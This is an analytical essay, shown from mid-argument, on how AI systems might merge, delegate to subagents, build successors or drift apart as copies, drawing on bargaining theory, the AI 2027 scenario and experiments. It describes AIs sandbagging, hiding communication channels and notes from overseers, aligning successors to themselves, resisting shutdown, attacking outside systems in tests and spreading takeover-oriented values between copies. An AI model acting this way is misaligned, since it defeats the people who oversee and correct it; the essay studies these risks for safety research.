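| Whole cake to Bob | 3 | 27 |

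The bet is worth making only if the disagreement is large enough, which in this example means that both are more than two-thirds sure of their colour. If each had been only 60% sure, betting the whole cake would have scored 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the robot would have cut the cake in half.

If the parties have the same beliefs, PA and PB are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's formula. So the weights stay fixed only when the parties have no disagreement to bet on. In a note for decision theorists in the 2008 message, Dai specified that the new AI should average the parties' beliefs as well as their utility functions. In the cake example, the new AI would then assign equal probability to red and green and cut the cake in half, leaving each party with 20 instead of the 27 it could have expected.

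*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes a similar limit for a planner that uses a single weight for each person. If each person considers a range of forecasts plausible, but no forecast is plausible to all of them, the planner can't respect all their shared preferences without giving at least one person zero weight.

The shifts compound over many observations. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and each day A assigns a probability of 0.6 to what then happens, while B assigns 0.5. After ten days A's weight is about six times B's, and after 25 days it is about 95 times B's, so a modest advantage in forecasting has given A nearly complete control. Critch stresses that this follows from Pareto optimality and isn't an extra assumption. If the parties refuse to let the weights shift, they pass up a deal that both would have preferred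 at the time of the agreement.

A merged agent's goals may therefore change over time, which makes mergers harder to recognise. If a successor builds telescopes for a year and then only factories, its design may have been rigged, or B may have fairly lost a bet. An observer would need to know what each party predicted at the start to tell which. In both cases there is still one agent, because the successor follows a single policy that the parties chose before it was switched on.

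In the cake example, each party gains only by its own estimate. Alice and Bob can't both be right, so one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, when they could have had 20 each. If the cake was really equally likely to be either colour, the bet is worth 15 to each of them. AIs that are good at forecasting might foresee this and talk until they agree, in which case the weights would hardly move.

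Critch and Russell assume that further talking between the parties would achieve nothing more. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for evidence that only the other party has seen. The mathematics is also limited because it treats the successor as separate from the world it acts on, although in practice others could copy or simulate it. Critch thinks that parties who ignore this might give their successor a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

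At least one small implementation exists. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent with shifting weights and studied its behaviour in a simple environment. Their experiment tests the rule for the successor's behaviour, but doesn't show whether rivals would agree to build one.

### Objections to adding up goals

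All of this mathematics starts from utility functions, but today's AIs don't have any that another system could read. This is why Gatlen doubts that Agent-5 could quickly extract its own values.

AIs might be able to combine their goals without writing down a utility function, if each can isolate the part of its network that evaluates how good an outcome is. Suppose A's part scores two plans 8 and 3, and B's part scores them 2 and 9. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the totals are 5.6 and 5.4, so the successor picks the first plan. But a powerful successor would search through vast numbers of plans, and some would get high scores only because they were unlike anything either network had processed. The successor could then choose a plan with a high combined score that didn't give A or B what they wanted.

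Another reply, from Dai, is that separable goals would be an advantage. AIs whose goals were easy to isolate could merge and outcompete the rest, provided they were otherwise almost as capable. Dai also thinks that self-improving AIs may end up with explicit goals anyway, because these are easier to protect against drift and manipulation. On this view, AIs with simple goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could merge most easily. Others might feel pressure to simplify their goals to join the winning bloc, perhaps before they understood what they were giving up.

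Dai's most general answer is that AIs could merge without utility functions by negotiating the design of a successor and building it together, with values that represent a compromise. Dai expects this to be much easier for AIs, and to take far fewer resources, than the closest human equivalent, which may be raising children together.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proposes an algorithm, DiBS, for a mediator that doesn't know the parties' utility functions and can only ask each of them in which direction it would most like to move from the current proposal. DiBS uses the answers to work towards a settlement step by step, keeping track of how far each party is from its favourite outcome. The paper suggests it could help people and language models that know what they want but can't put a number on it. Two AIs could use something similar to adjust a draft successor,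 but they would have to foresee how each change to the design would affect what the successor did years later, which is much harder than pointing to a preferred outcome.

Dai's answer avoids extracting each AI's goals, but makes the successor harder to check. If the successor used explicit utility functions, B could confirm that its own function appears in the code with the right weight. But when nobody can summarise the compromise design, B has to rely on testing, and a more capable A might know which tests B will run.

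One goal may also be much easier to satisfy than the other and crowd it out. Suppose each AI's utility is proportional to what it gets, and a coming discovery will halve the resources needed to build either factories or telescopes, with equal odds. A successor that weights the two goals equally will use all 100 units on whichever takes fewer resources to build, and the other goal will get nothing.

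Before the discovery, though, both AIs should welcome that arrangement. If they divided the units evenly, each would get 100 if its own goal became easier to achieve and 50 if it didn't, an average of 75. Under the merger, each has an even chance of 200 or nothing, an average of 100. An AI that dislikes this gamble has a utility function with diminishing returns, like the square root in the earlier example, and a successor that uses it will devote some units to both goals.

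A merger is more stable here than a coalition. In a coalition, the AI whose goal turned out to need more resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement as soon as it learned this. After a merger, that AI no longer exists, and the successor has no reason to revisit the agreement. Each AI still has a reason to lie during the talks, since it would like the weights to be based on false beliefs about how many resources its goal requires. And if both know beforehand that telescopes will take fewer resources, A won't accept equal weights.

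The objection that the AIs may reason in different ways is harder to answer. Critch and Russell allow for different beliefs, but they assume that both parties maximise expected utility. Some agents might not. Suppose that A and B must give an indivisible prize to one of them, and B cares about fairness, so it prefers a coin toss to either of them receiving the prize outright. An agent that maximises expected utility over who gets the prize can't have that preference, because the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results and so never exceeds the better one. If the successor has to maximise expected utility in this way, it can't act on B's concern for fairness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* traces the debate over fairness and Harsanyi's theorem back to the 1960s.

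Dai replied that AIs able to merge will adopt ways of making decisions that survive merging, just as an AI that can rewrite itself will end up with one it doesn't want to rewrite. Dai suspected that one existing theory of rational choice might already have this property, but had not looked into it closely. So this is a guess about how capable AIs would eventually make decisions, and it is little help in predicting what happens when two AIs meet before either has adopted such a method.

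### AIs that people can correct

Some researchers want to build corrigible AIs, meaning that people can shut down or change how these AIs work, and do the same to any successors and subagents they create. Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, also raises a difficulty for this approach, because a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that isn't corrigible in the same way.

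Suppose A's makers can correct it and nobody can correct B. If their successor obeys A's makers, B's goals last only as long as those people tolerate them. If B thinks they are 50% likely to remove its goals, a promised share of 40 is worth only 20 to it. If the successor obeys nobody, A has helped create what its makers designed it not to create. The same problem arises when two AIs answer to different people, unless those people can agree on who may switch off the successor. Two AIs that answer to the same people could merge without this conflict, since the successor could inherit the same controls.

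A treaty is still possible in these cases, because each AI keeps its own goals and controls. In *AI 2027*, for example, the two misaligned AIs merge, but the aligned Safer-4 makes a treaty instead.

Dai argues that safety methods designed to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Suppose four AIs each hold a quarter of the world's computing power, and only one is corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. If the other three merge, the corrigible AI faces a single opponent three times its size. How much this matters depends on how much better merging is than making treaties. If an enforcer can stop the others from attacking, the corrigible AI stays safe and loses only some efficiency by staying separate. If treaties between AIs are unreliable, developers who insist on corrigibility may leave their AI isolated, and they will be under pressure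 to give up corrigibility.

### Agents made of other agents

Harsanyi's formula keeps only the original AIs' utility functions and weights. Researchers have recently tried to describe merged agents whose parts continue to bargain. *Hierarchical Agency*, a talk on AI alignment, calls the lack of a good mathematical theory of agents composed of agents a critical gap. Such a theory should treat the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. *Richard Ngo*, a MATS page on the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher's current work, says existing frameworks still do poorly at describing agents that merge with or threaten one another.

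In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo himself proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. The agent has some tendency to organize its goals into a single system, but the goals bargain with that tendency and with each other. A goal that locks in its influence early can keep it even after other goals are backed by far more sophisticated reasoning. Ngo compares this to the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

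If an agent is a group with one set of goals and one way of settling its conflicts, such a system could be a single agent while its goals remained distinct. It would fall somewhere between the complete merger that Dai described and a coalition that either side can leave.

Ngo acknowledges the main weakness, that nothing outside the agent enforces these internal bargains. A later, wiser version of the agent might see an old promise as a mistake and break it. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments should expect its future self to break its own, so keeping them benefits every version. He calls the picture speculative and vague. Among other questions, he leaves open whether it can be described as an approximation to a formal bargaining solution, such as Critch and Russell's agents with shifting weights, for cases where agreements are hard to specify or enforce.

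Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, have since proved several theorems about when agents benefit from combining. They represent each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability for that outcome. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to one. An agent benefits if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the combined probabilities than when they follow its own.

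Suppose agent 1 gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and agent 2 gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. With equal weights, the combined agent gives them 93.75%, 3.125% and 3.125%. Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, because combining moves probability towards the outcome that both like best. If agent 1 instead starts at 60%, 30% and 10%, and agent 2 at 60%, 10% and 30%, each one's expected utility falls from about −0.90 to −0.97. Both still favour the same outcome, but not strongly enough to make up for what each loses on the other two.

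Lee and colleagues prove that combining agents in this way can benefit all of them only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the combined probability always lies between those of the two agents, and any change that helps one hurts the other, even when both favour the same outcome. If one gives that outcome 60% and the other 80%, the combined agent gives it about 71%, which is better for the first and worse for the second. With any number of outcomes, taking a simple average of the agents' probabilities can never benefit some of them without harming others. For some sets of agents, every choice of positive weights leaves at least one of them worse off.

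These impossibility results set a demanding standard, because they compare the combined agent with a world in which outcomes follow one agent's own probabilities. That is close to letting that agent rule alone. Rival AIs would compare a merger with war or an armed standoff, and many mergers that fail Lee and colleagues' test would still be better than either. An agent in this model can gain from a merger by this standard only because it sometimes brings about outcomes other than its favourite, and a partner with similar tastes can make it more consistent.

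The same paper shows that an agent can gain by joining a larger one while one of its own subagents loses, even though the subagents' combined probabilities are exactly the agent's own. An AI might therefore agree to a merger that is good for it overall but bad for one of the systems inside it, which would then have reason to resist the merger or break away.

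## Splits between an AI and its subagents or successors

Even an AI that has never merged with a rival may create systems that would gain by breaking away from it, either by delegating work to subagents or by building a successor. Like its developers, the AI has to get a capable system to pursue the goals its maker intended. If it fails, the new system can break away and become a second independent agent.

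### Handing over part of a task

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an AI that wants to save the world and needs money to do it. To get help, it creates a subagent that cares only about making money, so two systems with different goals now share the work. The subagent may then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money.

Suppose an AI that builds houses needs a subagent to design the stairs. A subagent that cares only about stairs may make the bedrooms worse to improve them. If the AI instead gives the subagent the whole goal of building a good house, the subagent is a second house-builder with a problem as large as the original. The AI needs a subagent that cares about stairs as part of a house, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to specify that. They also point out that a subagent may find it easier to convince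 its parent that it is doing the work than to do it.

The danger grows if the subagent becomes more capable than whatever checks it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an AI in which one part forms beliefs about the world and another judges its own success by those beliefs. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it can appear successful by fooling the first. Similarly, an AI that controls its subagents only by outwitting them could be fooled if they became more capable than it.

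Demski and Garrabrant think these problems may be manageable when an AI chooses its subagents' goals explicitly. But an AI that doesn't know how to solve a problem may search through many candidate programs and keep the one that performs best. That program may itself be an agent with goals that nobody chose. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker could produce one that likes kneading dough, because kneading led to good pizza in every trial. A clever enough program might also recognise the trials and behave well until they ended, leaving the parent unaware that it contained a separate agent.

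More testing may not expose such an agent. Suppose the parent needs a program that always outputs 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The parent can't understand the code, so it runs the program and watches the output. Some programs of a given length output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. The longest such delay grows with the program's length faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical amount of testing could make the parent certain that the program is safe. This is a worst case, and a parent that can understand the code has a much better chance of detecting the problem.

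### Trusting a more capable successor

A subagent can be useful even if it is less capable than its parent, but a successor is worth building only if it is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem of building a successor to royal succession. The parent has all the power at first, because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor has the power afterwards because it is far more intelligent.

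Even a successor that wanted to help its predecessor might struggle to work out how. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's wishes may be inconsistent, and the helper could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way.

Löb's theorem, which lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate, makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor by formal proof. Suppose an AI reasons by formal proof and accepts that anything its successor proves by the same rules is true. Then, for any statement X, the AI can prove that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An AI that trusts its future self without any reason avoids this contradiction, but it may put off a task forever because it always trusts itself to do it later. Neural networks don't reason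 purely by formal proof, so a real AI would probably rely on uncertain evidence, as people do when they appoint a successor.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reasons that people should fear a more capable AI. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, which starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Copying the original goal into the successor may not help. If each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor gains by eliminating its creator. Salib points out that the AI also faces a risk if it modifies itself instead of building something new, because if the modification changed its goals, the new version would not want to change them back.

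In Salib's account, an AI's decision about whether to improve itself depends on whether it can already do so, recognise the danger, and align the improved version with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't see the danger will go ahead, and may lose its goals. One that sees the danger but can't yet align a successor will hold back. Salib thinks that roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger but not to align a successor, so he predicts that AI progress will pause around that level, at least if AIs get to decide.

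They may not get their way, because developers can order an AI to work on its replacement and retrain it if it refuses. Other AIs may also go ahead. If ten AIs each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be 35%. Salib answers that AIs may find it easier than people to cooperate on a joint refusal. But each AI would need to know that the others were really refusing, the same problem that inspection and enforcers are supposed to solve in deals between rivals.

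### Agent-4 designs Agent-5

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two AIs try to align their successors, and only the second succeeds. The copies of Agent-3 try, to some extent, to align Agent-4 with the specification their developers wrote. They fail for much the same reasons as the developers, because they can't reliably tell success from failure and the people in charge are reluctant to give up performance for safety. Agent-4 then has to align Agent-5 with itself. Its copies work at 60 times human speed, so each can do about five years' thinking in a month.

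Agent-4's harder problem is deciding what it wants, which it would have to do even if it had a perfect technique for giving a successor a chosen goal. Training has left it with many drives, such as writing code that works, using computing power efficiently, and gaining knowledge and power. Some of these may be real goals, while others may be urges, or habits that were useful for getting something else.

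In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 mostly postpones the decision by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, so that the collective can work out the details later. A footnote explains that this isn't Agent-4's own goal. Agent-4 wants to do research and many other things, and it still has a good deal of "soul-searching" to do. It expects to be better placed to pursue its goals once Agent-5 has secured Agent-4's position.

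The two models therefore count as one agent only while Agent-5 keeps deferring to Agent-4 about what Agent-4 wants. Suppose Agent-4 decides, after more reflection, that it cares about curiosity and not about growth, and asks Agent-5 to stop gathering resources. Agent-5 might judge that this would leave Agent-4 exposed to its enemies, and refuse. They would then have split, because they would know the same facts but work toward different outcomes, with no procedure they both accepted for settling the disagreement. Agent-4 could do little about it, because Agent-5 would be far more capable and would control the computers.

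No such dispute occurs in *AI 2027*. Agent-5 works out how to align the next system with itself, so that system is tied to Agent-4's wishes only indirectly, yet by 2035 the Earth still reflects Agent-4's drives.

Gatlen's 2025 critique disputes that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 this quickly. Gatlen estimates a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 would align Agent-5 well enough within the month the story allows, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. If these guesses are right, Agent-4 would be wrong at least 65% of the times it believed it had succeeded, and in those cases it would have accidentally created a more powerful agent with different goals.

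More often, Agent-4 would know that it hadn't succeeded, and Gatlen expects it to stall. It might write code only slightly better than Agent-3's, or let a flawed practice through and then report the misbehaviour it caused as a reason to do more alignment research. Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance of a delay of at least three months if Agent-4 doubts the alignment, which implies about 46% overall. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 already holds back research that would lead to its replacement by an AI with other goals, so Gatlen mainly disagrees with the scenario about how soon Agent-4 would feel ready to go ahead.

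But China's DeepCent is only two months behind, and Gatlen accepts that such pressure would eventually force Agent-4 to proceed. Suppose Agent-4 thinks it has a 40% chance of building a faithful successor now. If it waits six months, that chance rises to 90%, but there is a 60% chance that it loses everything to a rival first. Waiting gives it a 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% chance of success, so it should build now, even though the successor will probably betray it.

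Researchers have started to ask current models about similar choices. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which an AI designing its successor must choose whether to follow the official specification or pass on its own values while appearing to comply. A model's answer to a two-option question is weak evidence of what it would do during months of real research.

### Where the Agent-4 collective could break

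In *AI 2027*, single copies of Agent-4 are used to being shut down in ordinary research, but medium-sized subdivisions try to preserve themselves and gain influence, as the whole collective does. *AI 2027* explains this the same way it explains the behaviour of human organisations. Survival and influence help with everything else, and groups that don't seek them tend to lose out to groups that do.

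If that is right, the collective is most likely to split between its subdivisions. Suppose one group of copies designs chips and another studies how neural networks work. Both need computing power, which is scarce at OpenBrain, for their experiments. If the collective decides to close the chip group, no copy objects to its own deletion, but the group may exaggerate its results to stay open. This is an ordinary budget dispute inside one agent, provided the group accepts the final decision. If the group secretly kept its copies running after the closure and continued its own programme, the collective would have split.

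Agent-5's collective lives through a century in six months, which gives it more time to divide. Institutions can rise and fall within it and new ideologies can spread, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. A shared memory bank helps hold its 400,000 copies together. Some copies run in small, extra-secure clusters for government users and are specially trained to keep secrets, but Agent-5 builds hidden loopholes so that they can still pass important information to the rest.

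The loopholes keep the clusters in contact but don't guarantee their loyalty. If the special training made one cluster care more about its user's secrets than about the collective, that cluster would not use the loophole. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't consider this possibility.

### Teams of current models

Experiments on teams of today's models show how a group can go wrong without splitting. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running the same model, in 12 scenarios where a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

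In ten scenarios, the AI team worked as a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns emailing one another to produce a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these scenarios on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. They asked the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same roles before writing its own proposal. AI graders scored each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric was based on the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

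The other two scenarios involved software. In each, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. One team had to write software that recommended news articles, and misinformation attracted more views. The other team's software had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

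Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In the lending scenario, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that refinanced automatically.

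The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, as shown below.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

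Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' original seven-point scale. Crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics, also judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

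The teams' emails and code reviews suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, didn't consider the ethics of the whole project. Some agents with broader roles objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news scenario, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it, despite having written a more balanced method itself.

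These teams were not split, because Shen and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same overall goal. The agents mostly differed in what they could see. A web-search agent that saw the whole lending plan might have objected, as the single agent did. The excluded agents came closer to a split, because they wanted a different proposal, but they did not carry out a rival plan against the team. The ethical constraint got lost when the manager divided the work. The result resembles Demski and Garrabrant's money-making subagent, except that no subagent had to acquire a goal of its own.

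The gap also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues found a large one for Claude Sonnet 4, but generally none for two OpenAI models. One of those scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, how the team was organised mattered little, but the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more.

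### Real incidents and a turf war

In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviewed three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the first, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. They used file names to create a hidden message board, shared methods of attack and called themselves a swarm. In the second, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in another test pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code and coordinated with copies in other test runs. In the third, a human hacking group known as GTG-1002 divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude subagents.

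The hackers' campaign was not a split, because each subagent did its assigned part and the campaign as a whole served the hackers. The OpenAI case is less clear. Anderson offers two readings: contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse, or the swarm was itself an agent, less aligned than its members. On the first reading, the number of agents stays the same. On the second, systems meant to work separately combined into one agent, which is closer to a merger.

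A combination like this can still split an AI from its subagents. Suppose AI o1 directs subagent s1, and AI o2 directs subagent s2, so the configuration is {o1, s1} {o2, s2}. If s1 and s2 abandon their tasks to work on a joint project, the configuration becomes {o1} {o2} {s1, s2}, and the number of agents rises from two to three. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson says an important question is how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group gives it.

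Anderson also argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help, and its goal is more likely to spread. He calls the evidence mixed, since the OpenAI swarm's goal never went beyond getting the test answers. His account of that case is provisional. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites investigations by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR that appeared on the same day as his review.

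Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers an experiment in which the agents did have different goals. Researchers had three copies of the same Claude model rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the experiment, the copies worked for four hours, assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and disabled each other's accounts. Anderson notes that some even used self-replicating malware for sabotage.

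The experiment shows how a conflict might go after a split, and how easily copies of one model can come into conflict. It doesn't show a split happening, because the copies had never been one agent. An AI could start the same kind of conflict by carelessly giving two subagents incompatible instructions. It could also end the conflict if both subagents reported to it and accepted its ruling, an option the copies in the experiment lacked.

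Some kinds of training could give subagents a more lasting reason to work against the whole system. Anderson warns that developers may reward each member of a team for its apparent share of the result. An agent trained this way could gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding its methods so that others couldn't use them. This is much less than having a plan of its own, but the training would teach agents to pursue their own scores at the team's expense.

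### What could keep a system whole

An AI has much more control over its subagents than an employer has over staff. It can create a subagent for ten minutes' work, show it only the files it needs, read everything it writes and then delete it. It can also test a subagent repeatedly from the same starting point, which makes it hard for the subagent to keep up a lie because it can't remember its earlier answers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers can ask Agent-3 to assess a plan, wipe its memory and ask again with a different account of who wrote the plan, to see whether its answer changes.

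An AI can also do many tasks without creating other agents. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an AI building a house could have a program search through designs for stairs, instead of creating an agent that cares about stairs. The program has no goals that could conflict with the AI's, although a powerful enough search might still turn up a design that contains an agent.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes aligning successors in small steps, so that each AI need only align a slightly more capable one. AIs may also find it easier than people do to interpret an AI's mind. Smaller steps make each handover easier but require more handovers. If each handover had an independent 99% chance of preserving the original goals and nobody corrected the failures, the goals would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 handovers. At 95% each, that chance would fall to 36%. Small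 steps therefore help most if an AI can detect a failed handover before the new system becomes too powerful to replace.

Review by other subagents is not a reliable check, since adding reviewers didn't close the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The threat of deletion may not deter much either, because a copy that doesn't care about its own survival, like a single copy of Agent-4, has little to lose by disobeying. Deleting the copy would prevent further harm, but the parent would first have to notice the disobedience.

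Short-lived subagents can also leave things behind in shared files, so a parent that deletes its subagents would have to search those files too. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the swarm's first message board, and the agents later set it up again. Some work also doesn't suit short-lived subagents. A project that lasts for months needs a system that remembers the first week and can change the plan, and a parent can do that job itself only if it has time to follow what all its subagents are doing.

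## Copies of one AI whose goals drift apart

An AI with a project too long for short-lived subagents could give the work to a copy of itself. The copy starts with the AI's own goals, so nobody has to specify new ones, but its goals may change within months. If the goals of only some copies change, one agent can become several, even though nobody built a rival.

### How identical copies diverge

Two copies of a language model have the same weights, but what they do also depends on their context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier messages each is working from. A copy at a shipping company and a copy at a hospital will behave differently from the first day. That difference normally disappears when the task ends and the next one starts with an empty context.

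Differences between copies last longer when the copies keep memories. Many AI agents write notes that they read in later tasks, so a copy that spends months with one employer keeps what it learned there. A host can also change its copy's weights by training it further. An insider or a hacker can tamper with the weights or the notes.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that some of these changes are easier to spot than others. People can read an agent's written description of itself and undo any edit to it. They can also read its memory, but can't easily tell how strongly a note will influence later decisions. Changes to the weights show up only in what the agent does.

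Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original description also restores its behaviour. An agent based on GPT-4.1 mini started with a description that told it to be careful. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and the agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. Comparing only the description files would not have revealed this difference between the restored agent and an unchanged copy. The test used five tasks and one family of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

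Memory can also weaken safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent accumulated memories of its past work, its rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### When different behaviour means different goals

Memory makes it harder to tell whether copies disagree because their goals have drifted apart or only because they have seen different things, since a saved note can record either a fact or a goal.

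Suppose copy a1 has a note that the northern port floods in March, so it sends ships elsewhere, while copy a2 has no such note and keeps using the port. Once a2 reads the note, the two agree. But if a1's note is instead an instruction to put the northern port's interests first, a2 can know about the note without adopting its goal. The two copies then know the same facts but want different things, even though their weights are identical.

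The number of agents depends on what a1 does when the other copies vote to delete the note. If a1 lets them, it still accepts the common procedure, and the copies are still one agent with a faulty memory. If a1 hides a backup of the note and keeps favouring the port, the copies have split.

Evaluators have no agreed way to distinguish goal drift from acceptable adaptation in real systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this an open challenge, giving the examples of changing priorities after new intelligence (acceptable adaptation) and pursuing a mistaken reading of the orders (goal drift).

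### How often a copy would change

Even a very reliable AI could soon produce a copy with changed goals if it ran in large numbers. Suppose, using invented odds, that there are 400,000 copies, as many as Agent-5 has in *AI 2027*, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a lasting change in its goals. The expected number of changes is 0.4 per day, or 2.8 per week, and the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − e^(−2.8), or about 94%. After a month, though, only about 12 copies would have changed, and the nearly 400,000 others could easily outvote or delete them.

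This calculation assumes that each copy changes independently of the others. Copies with the same weights and a shared memory are likely to react to the same event in the same way. If all 400,000 copies always changed together, an average of 0.4 copies would still change per day, but the chance of any change in a week would be only about seven in a million. After such a change, the copies would still be one agent, with new goals, so no split would occur.

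A case between these extremes is more likely to produce serious rivals. If a faulty update reached one datacentre that held half the copies, there would be two agents of 200,000 copies each, and neither could outvote the other.

A shared memory keeps copies similar but also exposes them to the same change. According to AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, the copies of Agent-3 read and write records of their internal states in one large database, which lets millions of them exchange complex thoughts. One changed copy could use such a database to change others. If the number of changed copies started at one and doubled every day, there would be more than 400,000 after 19 days.

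*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a LessWrong post, describes how misaligned values might spread between copies of one AI. In its scenario, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AIs, but in most tasks does nothing serious about it. Occasionally it leaves a note, in a form people can't read, that makes later copies care more about the issue. Those copies add notes of their own, until the concern is strong enough to motivate taking over the company. Values that involve gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. The post calls the risk speculative and reports no clear example. In the comments, one reader doubted that notes in plain text could turn current models into schemers, because the notes don't change the weights, which strongly limit what the models will do.

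Removing copies whose goals have changed may also leave behind the ones that are hardest to detect. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easily developers could detect it. The share of aligned agents fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of selection rounds grew tenfold. Drift slowed because selection also removed the agents that drifted fastest. Drift was much worse when few of the starting agents were naturally stable.

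Clymer and his co-authors also fine-tuned two real models repeatedly and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. LLaMA-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which their hypothesis didn't predict. Overall, they guess that this kind of drift either won't happen or won't matter much.

### Checksums, votes and resets

Copies can find and remove changes in several ways, the simplest of which is to compare checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file, and if it is well designed, almost any change to the file changes the number. Two copies can therefore confirm that their weights match without sending each other the weights. This would reveal further training, damage or tampering, unless whoever controls a copy's computer reports a false number. It wouldn't reveal differences in memory unless the copies also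 compared their notes, which differ for innocent reasons too.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital systems could keep their goals for far longer than any human institution has. Values always change a little when passed from one generation to the next, but computers can store exact copies of an entire AI mind in many places. Damage to one copy is harmless as long as most of the others are intact, and the chance that random damage alters a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method works for calculations, with several machines performing each step and passing on the most common answer.

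Voting can also correct random changes in judgement. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of reaching a decision that its original goals would not support. The chance that a majority does so is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that something misleads every copy at once, adding voters cannot bring the risk below 0.1%. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds and describing the problem to them in different ways.

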